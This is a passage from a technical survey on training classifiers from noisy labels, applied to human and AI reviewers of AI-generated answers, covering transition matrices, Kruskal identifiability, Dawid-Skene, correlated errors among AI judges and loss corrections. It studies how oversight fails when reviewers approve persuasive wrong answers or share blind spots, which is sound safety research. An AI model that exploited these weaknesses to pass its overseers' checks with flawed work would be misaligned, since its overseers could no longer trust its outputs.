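A developer who believes that reviewers are mostly right might well choose 49%. One in six of the answers the learner accepts as right would then be wrong, all of them from the hardest tier. The true limit prevents this mistake but leaves only wrong answers in the distilled set, so a classifier trained on that set alone would reject everything. Using the limits for tier D alone would help a little. The cut-offs there are 82.5% and 47.5%, so the learner could identify the right answers but never the wrong ones.

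Ambiguity causes less trouble because the rules concern only which label is more probable. Novelty is more dangerous because a limit measured on familiar tasks may not hold for new ones. When the limits are unknown, Cheng and colleagues estimate them from the noisy labels of each example's ten nearest neighbours. This worked well in their tests, but the estimated limits are only approximate, and if neighbouring examples fool the same reviewers, the labels on those examples would not correct one another.

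### Starting from the most probable label

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network*, use distilled examples to estimate a matrix for every example. They replace the clean label with the Bayes-optimal label Y*, the most probable clean label for each example:

T*ᵢⱼ(x) = P(Ỹ = j | Y* = i, x)

An answer that is 60% likely to be right now counts as right, and its ambiguity becomes part of the noise. Unlike the clean label, Y* is fixed once x is known, so the learner no longer has to estimate a probability for each class. But Yang and colleagues say that estimating either kind of matrix from noisy data alone is still ill-posed, meaning that more than one solution fits the data.

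The method first collects distilled examples, using one limit ρₘₐₓ for all flip rates. It then trains a network to predict each distilled example's noisy label from the example and its inferred best label. This network outputs a matrix for any example x, and the last step uses these matrices to train a classifier on all the data.

The network has to learn about noise from examples that have little of it. An example qualifies only if more than (1 + ρₘₐₓ)/2 of its labels agree. If ρₘₐₓ is 49%, the threshold is 74.5%, so fewer than 25.5% of the labels on any training example differ from the inferred one. In the five-tier example, the network would have to extrapolate from the wrong answers in tiers A and B to the wrong answers in tier D, which 65% of reviewers approve. The distilled set treats every answer in tier E as right, so the network would also learn that reviewers make few mistakes on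 the hardest work.

### Confidence scores

Annotators can also say how sure they are. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* assumes that every noisy label comes with a score c(x), the probability that this label is correct. If the recorded label is i, Bayes' rule gives the diagonal entry of the matrix:

Tᵢᵢ(x) = c(x) · P(Ỹ = i | x) / P(Y = i | x)

A network trained on the noisy labels estimates the probability in the numerator, and the current classifier estimates the denominator. The method alternates between updating the matrices and training the classifier. For each class other than an example's recorded label, the method uses the average entry from examples recorded as that class.

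With more than two classes, the method also needs the distribution of mistakes among the wrong labels. It assumes that this distribution depends only on the true class, and estimates it from anchor points. With two classes, only one wrong label is possible, so the method needs neither the assumption nor the anchor points.

When an answer is either right or wrong, the correct confidence score for a verdict on it is 0 or 1, and a reviewer who could report that score would already know the answer. In practice, scores can only be right on average over similar verdicts. A reviewer whose scores were right in this sense would be 59% confident when approving an answer in tier D, where 47.5 of every 80 approvals are correct, and 50% confident in tier E. These scores would indicate to the learner that approvals of the hardest answers are unreliable.

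Confidence scores are therefore useful only if judges know when a task is beyond them. Judges may know this when a task is ambiguous, since someone who notices two readings of a sentence can report low confidence. But a reviewer who misses a flaw may have no reason for doubt. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched an AI's answer became more confident in it even when it was wrong. On novel tasks, reviewers also lack the feedback that would teach them how much to trust their own judgement.

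The published experiments did not test this kind of overconfidence. The researchers added random errors to the scores, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of up to 0.6, and the method still performed well. On Clothing1M, a collection of a million automatically labelled pictures from shopping sites, the method was 73.4% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the next best. But the scores for that test came from a classifier the researchers had trained and calibrated on clean labels. Developers without clean labels for hard tasks could not produce scores this way.

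### Causal models

Unlabelled examples can sometimes help to separate the truth from the noise. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, give the example of photographs of house numbers. The digit on the plate partly determines what the picture looks like, together with hidden factors Z such as lighting and font. If the label causes the example in this way, pictures of the same digit tend to form clusters, even without labels. The model describes the whole process:

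P(x, Ỹ, Y, Z) = P(Y) · P(Z) · P(x | Y, Z) · P(Ỹ | Y, x)

Their method, CausalNL, trains one pair of networks to infer Y and Z from the picture, and another pair to reconstruct the picture and its noisy label. Z has so few dimensions that the networks must also use Y to reconstruct the picture well, which pushes Y towards the natural clusters. The method matches these clusters to the classes using examples whose noisy labels seem reliable. CausalNL separated two crescent-shaped groups of points with 45% noise, where two earlier methods failed. Yao and colleagues say that modelling the examples encourages identifiability, which is weaker than proving it.

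The approach suits photographs better than reviews of AI work. When a language model writes an answer, the answer's content determines whether it is right, so the example causes the label. The distribution of answers therefore need not contain any information about which ones are right. Answers are more likely to cluster by topic or style, and reliable examples could not make those clusters separate right answers from wrong ones.

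*Rethinking the Value of Labels for Instance-Dependent Label Noise Learning* (Deng, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) keeps the causal approach but does not model the transition matrix, because the matrix is not identifiable. It instead infers separate factors for the content and style of each example.

In *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024, published at a 2025 conference), Li, Chang and colleagues divide each example into two components. One determines the true label and is unaffected by hidden disturbances such as shadows. The other is sensitive to them and influences the annotator's mistakes. They prove that a causal version of T(x) is identifiable if the learner recovers the sensitive component. This version describes what would happen to the noisy label if one could set the true label directly.

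The theorem replaces one hidden quantity with another, since the learner still needs an estimate of the unobserved true label, as noted in the proof. In practice, the method treats noisy labels that a network fits easily as correct. It would therefore accept the false approvals in tier E, which are easy to fit because they are consistent. The two components may also be impossible to separate when difficulty comes from incompetence. For example, the same subtle flaw that makes a proof wrong can also mislead the reviewer.

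### When tier D can be solved

A much simpler structure is enough in one case. Suppose that the learner knows which answers belong to tier D, that the tier contains both right and wrong answers, that the flip rates are constant within it, and that they sum to less than one. The learner then finds just two approval levels, 65% and 95%. The lower one gives a false approval rate of 65%, and the upper one a false rejection rate of 5%. The learner can now solve for p:

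p = (approval rate − 0.65) / 0.30

An approval rate of 65% gives p = 0 and one of 95% gives p = 1, although most reviewers approve both kinds of answer. If the tier also contained an ambiguous answer with an approval rate of 86%, the learner would assign it a 70% probability of being right.

The learner needs enough data to distinguish the two levels. With one verdict on each of many unrelated answers, it can estimate only the average approval rate of 80%. About 40 verdicts on comparable answers are enough to place 65% two standard errors below the 80% cut-off. More noise makes estimation harder even if one matrix fits all the examples. Ma and colleagues found that VolMinNet's estimates became much worse once more than half the labels were wrong, even with symmetric noise.

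A reviewer of novel AI work could check some of the four conditions, but only in part:

- *The tier is known.* Reviewers can sort answers by subject or by how long they took to check, but a persuasive wrong answer may look easy. Sorting mistakes matter. If a few wrong answers from tier B end up in tier D, the lowest approval rate falls to 20% and the cut-off to 57.5%, so the learner accepts all the wrong answers that belong in tier D.
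- *Both right and wrong answers occur.* On a new kind of problem, a model might get everything wrong. The learner would then see only the 65% level, and could not tell from verdicts alone whether those answers were wrong or merely unpopular.
- *The flip rates are constant.* Suppose reviewers approve 45% of plainly written wrong answers and 85% of polished ones. The learner finds three levels and may notice that something is amiss. But it could also take the polished answers for ambiguous ones that are 80% likely to be right. Finding only two levels would not prove that the rates are constant either.
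- *The flip rates sum to less than one.* In the reversed regime, the learner again finds two levels, but it takes the higher one for the right answers and gets every answer wrong. The verdicts would be the same if the labels were the other way round, so they offer no warning.

Recent theory still assumes the last condition. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026), for example, lets the matrices vary between examples but assumes they are all diagonally dominant, which with two verdicts implies that the flip rates sum to less than one. To test this condition, reviewers would need some answers they can verify another way, such as proofs that a computer later checks.

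## Using several labels per task

If several reviewers judge each answer, a learner can count how often they agree as well as how often they approve. It can estimate the flip rates from these counts without any clean labels, provided that the reviewers err independently.

### Solving for the flip rates

Suppose that three reviewers with the same flip rates judge every answer. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* derives equations for this case. With p now standing for the share of answers that are right, they are

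- m₁ = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a, the chance that one reviewer approves
- m₂ = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)a², the chance that two reviewers both approve
- m₃ = p(1 − r)³ + (1 − p)a³, the chance that all three approve

The squares and cubes rely on independence: once we know whether an answer is right, one reviewer's verdict tells us nothing more about another's.

In tier D, the three chances are 80%, 66.25% and 56.6%. Let s be the sum of the two unknown approval rates, 1 − r and a, and let q be their product. Then m₂ = s·m₁ − q and m₃ = s·m₂ − q·m₁, so s = 1.6 and q = 0.6175. The two numbers with this sum and product are 0.95 and 0.65, the true approval rates for right and wrong answers. The first equation then gives p = 0.5.

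Two reviewers would not be enough, because they would give only two equations for three unknowns. For example, if 80% of the answers were right, and reviewers rejected 12.5% of those and approved half of the wrong ones, m₁ and m₂ would be the same as in tier D. Only m₃ would differ, and only slightly, at 56.1% instead of 56.6%. The learner would need three verdicts on each of about 1,000 answers to separate the two explanations by two standard errors.

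### Kruskal's rank condition

Liu and colleagues prove that three independent labels from the same transition matrix are necessary and sufficient to identify T(x), if the labels are informative. Informative here means that the matrix has full rank, which for two verdicts requires only that r + a does not equal one.

Their proof of sufficiency uses a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in the 1970s. The *Kruskal rank* of a matrix, Kr(M), is the largest number k such that every set of k rows is linearly independent. For K classes and n reviewers, whose matrices may differ, the matrices are identifiable up to a swap of the class names if

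Kr(M₁) + … + Kr(Mₙ) ≥ 2K + n − 1

With two classes and three reviewers, the right-hand side of the condition is 6. Each informative matrix has rank 2, so the three ranks add up to exactly 6 and the condition holds. With two reviewers, the ranks add up to 4, but the condition requires 5.

The condition fails in tier E, where both rows of the matrix are (0.95, 0.05), so its Kruskal rank is 1. The ranks of three reviewers add up to only 3, and hiring more does not help, because the ranks of n such reviewers add up to n and the condition requires n + 3. Their verdicts look just like those of careful reviewers who see only right answers and reject 5% of them by mistake.

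Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, object that it is unclear what full rank means as a property of an annotator. They treat the labels as draws from a mixture of distributions, one for each class, and conclude that 2K − 1 labels per example are necessary and sufficient for K classes. This is again three labels for two classes, but 19 for ten. They say that their result does not require informative labels, but that cannot hold in tier E, where the label distributions for right and wrong answers are identical.

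### Pooling hard questions

Kruskal's theorem also requires every class to have a positive probability. A single question with a definite answer does not meet this condition, because the answer under review belongs to only one class. If that answer is a false proof from tier D, even a million verdicts on it show only that 65% of reviewers approve. Pairs of reviewers both approve 42.25% of the time, but this is 65% squared and adds no information. The learner can therefore estimate one row of the matrix but cannot tell which row it is.

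The learner therefore has to pool the proof with other answers, both right and wrong, that have the same flip rates. Methods that estimate T(x) from single labels need similar assumptions about which examples to pool.

Pooling too broad a range of tasks produces a wrong estimate that fits the data perfectly. If the learner pools all five tiers, the chances that one label approves, that two both approve and that three all approve are 70.5%, 60.8% and 55.2%. The table compares the solution of the equations with the true averages.

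| | Solution of the equations | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 71% | 50% |
| Wrong answers approved | 19% | 46% |
| Right answers rejected | 8% | 5% |

The estimated rates put the cut-off at 55%, which is too low to change any decision, so the error rate stays at 20%. Adding a fourth reviewer could reveal the problem, because all four would approve 50.6% of the time according to the estimates, but actually do so 51.1% of the time. However, the learner would need a lot of data to detect this difference, and it would not show which answers to separate.

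Although these reviewers don't influence one another, their errors are no longer independent given the truth. If one reviewer approves a wrong answer, the task is probably from a hard tier, where the next reviewer is likely to approve the answer too.

The last ambiguity is which class is which. In tier D, the equations yield approval rates of 95% and 65% but do not determine which rate belongs to the right answers. The usual remedy is to assume that reviewers do better than chance. With two verdicts, this only requires r + a to be less than one, which is true in tier D. *Clusterability* makes the stronger assumption that each class's own label is its most common one, which is false in tier D. In the reversed regime, even the weaker assumption is false.

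### Dawid-Skene and GLAD

Reviewers also differ in skill. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene's model of 1979, which is still a standard way to combine labels, gives each judge a separate transition matrix that applies to every task. It assumes that the judges err independently given the truth. A learner usually fits it with the expectation-maximisation algorithm:

1. Guess the clean labels, for instance by majority vote.
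2. Estimate each judge's flip rates by comparing their verdicts with the guesses.
3. Use those rates to calculate how likely each answer is to be right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting each answer by these probabilities, until the estimates settle.

The model's verdict can differ from the majority's. Suppose the learner has found the true rates for tier D, and the first two of three reviewers approve an answer while the third rejects it. The chance of this pattern is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.5% for a right answer and 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 14.8% for a wrong one, so the answer is 77% likely to be wrong. A learner that follows these probabilities accepts only answers that all three reviewers approve. It misjudges 21% of the answers in tier D, compared with 36% for a majority vote.

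GLAD, which Jacob Whitehill and colleagues proposed in 2009, adds the difficulty of the task. If judge i has skill αᵢ and task j has easiness βⱼ, which is always positive, then

P(judge i is right on task j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ))

In GLAD, a judge with skill 2 is right 98% of the time when β is 2, 73% when it is 0.5 and 55% when it is 0.1. As β falls to zero, every judge's accuracy approaches one half, which is no better than guessing. However hard the task, a competent judge, meaning one with positive skill, is never more likely to be wrong than right.

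GLAD therefore cannot describe the wrong answers in tier D, which the same reviewers judge correctly 35% of the time. In GLAD, an accuracy below one half requires negative skill, but these reviewers catch 95% of the wrong answers in tier A, so their skill must be positive. When 65% of reviewers approve a wrong answer in tier D, GLAD fits their labels best by treating the answer as right and fairly difficult. In tier E, where 95% approve a wrong answer, the best fit treats it as right and easy.

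A small change to the formula would allow for misleading tasks. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) uses a model from educational testing that adds a separate term for each question, so a hard enough question can push anyone's accuracy below one half. But the paper fits this model to benchmark results where the correct answers are known. Without those answers, a question that misleads 65% of judges is hard to tell from one that 65% get right.

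### Borrowing labels from similar examples

Most datasets have only one label per example. *Clusterability* therefore treats the labels of an example's two nearest neighbours as repeat labels. This requires all three examples to belong to the same true class, though the learner doesn't need to know which one. Its method, HOC, converts each example into a neural network's internal features, finds its two nearest neighbours, and counts how often each combination of one, two and three labels occurs. It then searches for the matrix and class shares that best reproduce these counts.

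The paper proves that the solution is unique if the neighbours share a class, the matrix has full rank, and the correct label is the most common one for each class. Almost every example contributes to the estimate, whereas anchor-point methods depend on a few examples whose class is nearly certain. On the researchers' own set of human labels for CIFAR-10, HOC reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 83.5% for plain training.

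The neighbour condition holds for fewer examples when labels are noisy, because the network learns its features from those labels. On CIFAR-10, nearly all examples shared a class with both neighbours when the network had learned from clean labels. The share fell to 89% with 20% instance-dependent noise and to 80% with 40%. On CIFAR-100, it fell to 84% and 68% at the same noise levels.

The method is harder to apply to reviews of AI work, because the nearest neighbour of a correct proof may be the same proof with one false line, which has the opposite label. A novel task may have no close neighbours, so the method would use labels from unrelated tasks and count real differences between the tasks as reviewers' errors.

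Nguyen and colleagues also use neighbours, but they estimate each example's noisy posterior and draw as many artificial labels from it as their theorem requires. Their method is competitive on standard image benchmarks. But the artificial labels add no new reviewer judgements, so they cannot correct a mistake shared by the whole neighbourhood.

### When reviewers share their mistakes

Suppose three reviewers always agree because they all learned the same rule of thumb. In tier D, they approve 80% of the answers, so m₁, m₂ and m₃ are all 80%. The only solution in which reviewers beat chance has both flip rates at zero and 80% of answers right. The learner therefore estimates that the reviewers make no errors, although they approve 65% of wrong answers.

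Much weaker dependence between reviewers is also harmful. In the next table, the three reviewers give the same verdict on a random share of the tier D answers, as if two had copied the third, and judge the rest independently. Each reviewer's flip rates stay the same throughout.

| Answers with a common verdict | Estimated false approvals | Estimated false rejections | Estimated share right |
|---|---|---|---|
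| None | 65% | 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% | 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 14% | 6% | 83% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 80% |

If reviewers copy on one answer in ten, the estimated share of right answers rises from 50% to 79%. The equations treat all agreement beyond chance as a result of reviewers finding the right answer, so shared mistakes make the reviewers look more accurate.

*Max-MIG* (2019) describes how such dependence can arise among human experts when several junior experts take advice from the same senior one. Its method can handle their correlated mistakes, but it assumes that labels depend on the data only through the true label, which excludes noise that depends on difficulty.

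*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes a way to check, without clean labels, whether classifiers' errors are independent. With four classifiers, a learner can solve the equations for each group of three and compare the results. In the paper's experiments, the solutions agreed when the errors were nearly independent and disagreed when they were strongly correlated. The check can detect shared errors when some classifiers share more of them than others. If all four share them equally, as the judges do in the table, every group of three gives the same wrong estimate.

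A larger panel does not solve the problem either. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a panel grows, the error rate of its majority vote approaches the probability that shared circumstances lower the members' accuracy below one half. In the five-tier example that probability is 20%, the same as the error rate of plain training.

### Correlated errors in people and AI judges

Evidence on people is limited. In CIFAR-10N, all three crowdworkers agreed on a wrong label for only about one image in 200, but those images were easy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, offers a comparison with AI. The test uses items from three datasets about whether one sentence follows from another or which of two explanations is more plausible, with 100 human labels per item. Kohli expresses correlation as a number of *effective votes*,

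effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors.

Nine AI judges from seven model families provided 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for the human annotators. This comparison favours people because the truth is defined as the majority of the 100 human labels, so a mistake that most people share does not count as an error.

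All nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items from one of the datasets. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, and Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of gaps like this one, even with access to the correct labels. Some of the 51 items may be ambiguous, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed.

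Questions with definite answers show similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, fewer than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Shared false approvals are the most serious case for training. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that a majority vote by a panel of AI validators rejected only 19.2% of invalid outputs. Letting a small minority veto an output raised this to 30.9%, so more than two thirds of invalid outputs still passed, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of valid ones. The veto helps for the same reason that a single rejection was decisive in tier D.

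Repeated answers from one model share that model's errors, so they are not equivalent to answers from independent reviewers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models make rough numerical estimates. Each model's repeated answers to a question scattered almost independently around its average for that question. But these averages were wrong, and their errors were strongly correlated across models (0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values). Averaging many answers therefore removes the scatter but leaves the shared error.

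Unanimous mistakes can be rare. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. On inspection, only four of the six were genuine errors. Each of these four came from a shared convention or heuristic, such as the same modelling assumption in a chemistry problem, and no method that looks only at agreement could have flagged them.

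### Whether correlation rises with capability

Two large studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate pairs agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the study controlled for models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

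More recent models fit this pattern when they act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two responses was better. Three frontier models from different companies were 91% to 93% accurate, with an average error correlation of 0.56, so they provided 1.4 effective votes. Five smaller open models were 66% accurate on the same pairs, with an average error correlation of 0.20. The frontier models' majority vote was still much more accurate, at 93% compared with 71%, because they made far fewer mistakes individually.

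Hossain and colleagues also found that a low correlation can be misleading. They reversed the reference labels on pairs where a group of judges with a known bias already favoured the other response. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but the accuracy of decisions with at least 75% support dropped to 79%.

More capable models tend to fail in more similar ways, but there are exceptions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on common-sense traps. The five pairs with the most similar failures all came from a group of weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in all five of the least similar pairs.

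Jo and colleagues question how much of the measured correlation reflects shared blind spots. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the correlation in two large benchmarks disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But allowing for difficulty can also hide real dependence. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the errors seemed almost independent, because the analysis classed any question that all of those models got wrong as hard. The correlation reappeared once they added other companies' models. They prove that, with enough hidden factors, any pattern of right and wrong answers is consistent with independent judges.

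Hossain and colleagues tried to avoid this circularity by using the smaller models' errors to measure difficulty for the frontier models. The correlation among six frontier judges barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. This is evidence for shared blind spots over difficulty as the cause of the correlation, although weaker judges may not reveal which questions are hard for stronger ones. Either cause breaks the independence that the three-label equations assume, unless the learner models it. Pooling the five tiers broke independence even though no reviewer copied another.

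## Loss correction, robust losses and sample selection

Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits a label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. If a model rates an answer 80% likely to be right, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the reviewer approved the answer and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if the reviewer rejected it. A learner that has estimated reviewers' flip rates from anchor points or repeated labels can use T to correct this loss. A learner can also choose a different loss that tolerates errors, or leave out examples whose labels look wrong.

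### Backward and forward correction

Patrini and colleagues adapted two corrections to deep networks. *Backward correction* replaces the loss for each label with a weighted sum of the losses for all labels, using the inverse of the transition matrix:

corrected losses = T⁻¹ × original losses

With two verdicts, this gives

- loss for an approval = [(1 − a) · L(right) − r · L(wrong)] / (1 − r − a)
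- loss for a rejection = [(1 − r) · L(wrong) − a · L(right)] / (1 − r − a)

In tier D of the five-tier example, reviewers approve 65% of wrong answers and reject 5% of right ones, so the denominator is 0.3. For the model that rates an answer 80% likely to be right, the corrected loss is −0.01 for an approval and 4.61 for a rejection. If the answer is wrong, the average corrected loss is 0.65 × (−0.01) + 0.35 × 4.61 = 1.61. If the answer is right, the average is 0.22. Both averages equal the uncorrected loss for a correct label.

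The two averages agree for any prediction and any loss if T is known and invertible. The correction doesn't require the majority verdict to be correct. It works even in the reversed regime, where wrong answers get more approvals than right ones, if the learner knows the rates. It fails in tier E, where 1 − r − a is zero.

Backward correction is unstable when there are few labels per example. As the model becomes certain that an approved answer is right, L(wrong) grows without limit, so the corrected loss for the approval falls towards minus infinity. Training can then keep reducing the loss just by making the model more confident. A small denominator also magnifies chance fluctuations in the verdicts. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix and inverting the result, which amounts to assuming less noise.

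*Forward correction* adjusts the prediction to account for label noise and leaves the loss unchanged. The model estimates p, the probability that the answer is right, and the learner uses the flip rates to convert p into a predicted approval rate.

For p = 80% in tier D, the predicted approval rate is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 89%. The loss is then −ln 0.89 = 0.12 for an approval and −ln 0.11 = 2.21 for a rejection. Over many verdicts on a wrong answer, the loss is lowest when the predicted approval rate matches the actual 65%, which happens at p = 0.

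The guarantee again requires a known, invertible T, as well as a flexible enough model and a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as cross-entropy. It is weaker than the guarantee for backward correction because it covers only the best-fitting model, not every prediction made during training. But forward correction avoids computing T's inverse and did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments.

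Both corrections need the right matrix. In the five-tier example, anchor points give an estimated flip rate of 5% in each direction. With these rates, forward correction would give a wrong answer from tier D a (0.65 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 67% probability of being right, and so accept it.

### Losses that tolerate noise

Some losses need no matrix. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss *symmetric* if its values for all K possible labels sum to a constant C, whatever the prediction. Mean absolute error is symmetric. It equals 2 − 2f, where f is the probability the model gave the recorded label, so the sum over all labels is always 2K − 2.

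Suppose that the noise is symmetric too, with a flip rate of δ. If R is the average loss on clean labels, then

average noisy loss = (1 − δ) · R + δ/(K − 1) · (C − R)

The right-hand side equals a constant plus [1 − δK/(K − 1)] · R. If δ is below (K − 1)/K, the coefficient of R is positive, so the model with the lowest noisy loss also has the lowest clean loss. The learner doesn't need to know δ. Unlike the guarantee for plain training, this result also covers models too simple to represent the noisy posterior.

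Ghosh and colleagues prove two extensions for cases where some model has zero clean loss. The first allows the flip rate to vary between examples, provided it stays below (K − 1)/K and the errors fall evenly on the wrong labels. The second covers class-conditional noise where the correct label is the most common one in every class. The first extension is an exception to the claim in *Improve Noise Tolerance of Robust Loss via Noise-Awareness* (2023) that all conventional theory of robust losses assumes noise that is independent of the example.

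With two verdicts, however, all three results require flip rates below one half. They cover tiers A to C, where plain training also succeeds given enough data, but not tier D, where wrong answers are labelled right 65% of the time. If a model assigns probability p to such an answer being right, its mean absolute error averages 0.65 × 2(1 − p) + 0.35 × 2p = 1.3 − 0.6p. This is lowest at p = 1, so training pushes the model to assign probability 1 to the wrong verdict.

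Mean absolute error is also hard to train with. Cross-entropy multiplies the gradient of f, the probability the model assigns to the given label, by 1/f, so examples with low f have the most influence. Mean absolute error gives all examples the same multiplier, which limits the influence of wrong labels but also of difficult correct ones. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) compared the two losses on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. Accuracy with mean absolute error never exceeded 38.3% in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven passes.

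Their *generalised cross-entropy* is a compromise between the two:

L = (1 − f^q) / q

Generalized cross-entropy approaches cross-entropy as q goes to zero and is proportional to mean absolute error at q = 1. Its multiplier on the gradient of f, the probability the model gives the recorded label, is f^(q−1). When f is 1%, the multiplier is 100 for cross-entropy, about 4 for q = 0.7 and 1 for mean absolute error.

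Robustness declines as q falls. Under symmetric noise, the clean loss of the model that fits the noisy labels best exceeds the lowest possible by at most

δ · (K^(1−q) − 1) / [q · (K − 1 − δK)]

The bound is zero at q = 1 and grows as δ approaches (K − 1)/K. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) refines this family by turning any loss into a symmetric one, but its guarantee is also for uniform noise.

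### Peer loss

Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, found a way to handle unequal flip rates without knowing them. The learner computes the usual loss for an example, then subtracts the loss for a mismatched pair, made up of the prediction for one random example and the label of another:

peer loss = L(prediction for x, label of x) − L(prediction for x′, label of x″)

The second term removes the reward for approving everything when most verdicts are approvals. In tier D, half the answers are right. If each disagreement between prediction and verdict counts as a loss of one, a model that accepts every answer has a peer loss of zero, because it disagrees with 20% of the matching verdicts and 20% of the mismatched ones. A perfect model disagrees with 35% of the matching verdicts and 50% of the mismatched ones, so its peer loss is −0.15. Minimizing peer loss therefore favors the perfect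 model, whereas plain training favors the model that accepts everything, because it disagrees with fewer matching verdicts.

Liu and Guo prove that if noise is class-conditional and the flip rates r and a sum to less than one, the average peer loss on noisy labels is 1 − r − a times the average on clean labels. Minimising peer loss then also minimises the error rate if the two classes are equally common. Otherwise, the error rate may exceed the minimum by up to the difference between the class shares. Weighting the second term of peer loss can remove this excess, but the correct weight depends on the flip rates.

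An unrestricted learner that minimizes peer loss built on 0-1 loss accepts exactly those answers whose approval rate is above the overall average. In the five-tier example that average is 70.5%, so the learner rejects the wrong answers in tier D and its error falls from 20% to 10%, even though the noise is not class-conditional. This improvement depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If only 20% of the answers in each tier were right, the average approval rate would be 56%, and the learner would accept all wrong answers in tiers D and E. An AI model attempting hard, unfamiliar tasks may well be wrong that often.

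In tests on small datasets, peer loss sometimes beat backward correction that used the true flip rates. On a balanced dataset with 40% of the labels in each class flipped, peer loss reached 82% accuracy, backward correction 75% and plain training 63%. On another dataset, with unequal classes and flip rates of 20% and 40%, backward correction reached 76% and peer loss 67%. All the noise in these tests was artificial and class-conditional.

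### The limit for any fixed loss

Suppose reviewers approve an answer with probability s, and the model can make any prediction h for it, independently of its predictions for other answers. The average loss on that answer is

s · L(h, approve) + (1 − s) · L(h, reject)

The best h depends only on s, so any loss that uses the same formula for every answer leads to the same prediction for two answers with the same approval rate. The next table gives the result for an answer with an approval rate of 65%.

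| Training method | Estimated chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 65% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 89% |
| Mean absolute error | 100% |
| Forward correction with flip rates of 5% and 5% | 67% |
| Forward correction with the rates of tier D | 0% |
| Peer loss over all five tiers | 0% |

The last two methods correctly reject a wrong answer from tier D, but they would also reject an unpopular right answer that 65% of reviewers approve. The first four would accept both. No choice of q or of a single matrix can distinguish the two answers.

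Forward correction with T(x) can help because its loss differs between answers with different flip rates. Other data, such as clean labels for some of the answers, can also help. So can a restricted model, since it cannot fit each answer separately. A model that can express only simple rules may recover the true rule if that rule is simple and the reviewers' mistakes are complicated. But the restriction makes matters worse if the mistakes follow the simpler rule, such as approving whatever sounds confident.

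### When the true matrix is not enough

Researchers have often blamed poor results from loss correction on errors in the estimated noise matrix. Feng, Zhi and colleagues tested this explanation in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* by giving forward correction the exact matrix used to add artificial label noise to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained an 18-layer network for 800 passes through the data instead of their usual 120. Accuracy on clean test images peaked early, above that of uncorrected training, and then fell until the two were level.

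They attribute the fall to memorisation. The guarantee for forward correction assumes unlimited data, but the network sees a finite set of images, usually with one label each, and is large enough to fit every label separately. For a single approval, the forward loss is

−ln [(1 − r) · p + a · (1 − p)]

If r + a is below one, then 1 − r is greater than a, so this loss is lowest at p = 1, and the loss for a single rejection is lowest at p = 0. A network that fits each verdict perfectly therefore repeats it, as it would without the correction. Zhang and Sabuncu had already observed this in 2018.

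Forward correction slows the process down. Suppose a model gives an approved answer from tier D a 50% chance of being right. Uncorrected training pulls the prediction towards 100%. Forward correction pulls it towards the probability that an approved answer is right, given the current prediction, which is 0.95 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 59%. But once the prediction reaches 59%, the target becomes 68%, and it keeps rising until the model is certain. Early in training, before this has gone far, the network has mostly learned patterns shared by many images, which would explain the peak.

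With more than two classes, a network that memorises under forward correction does not always reproduce the recorded label. In an example by Feng and colleagues, 45% of birds and 40% of dogs are labelled "dog", so the network predicts "bird" whenever the label is "dog". This corrects some errors and creates others. Their proof that corrected and uncorrected training end at about the same accuracy applies to symmetric noise.

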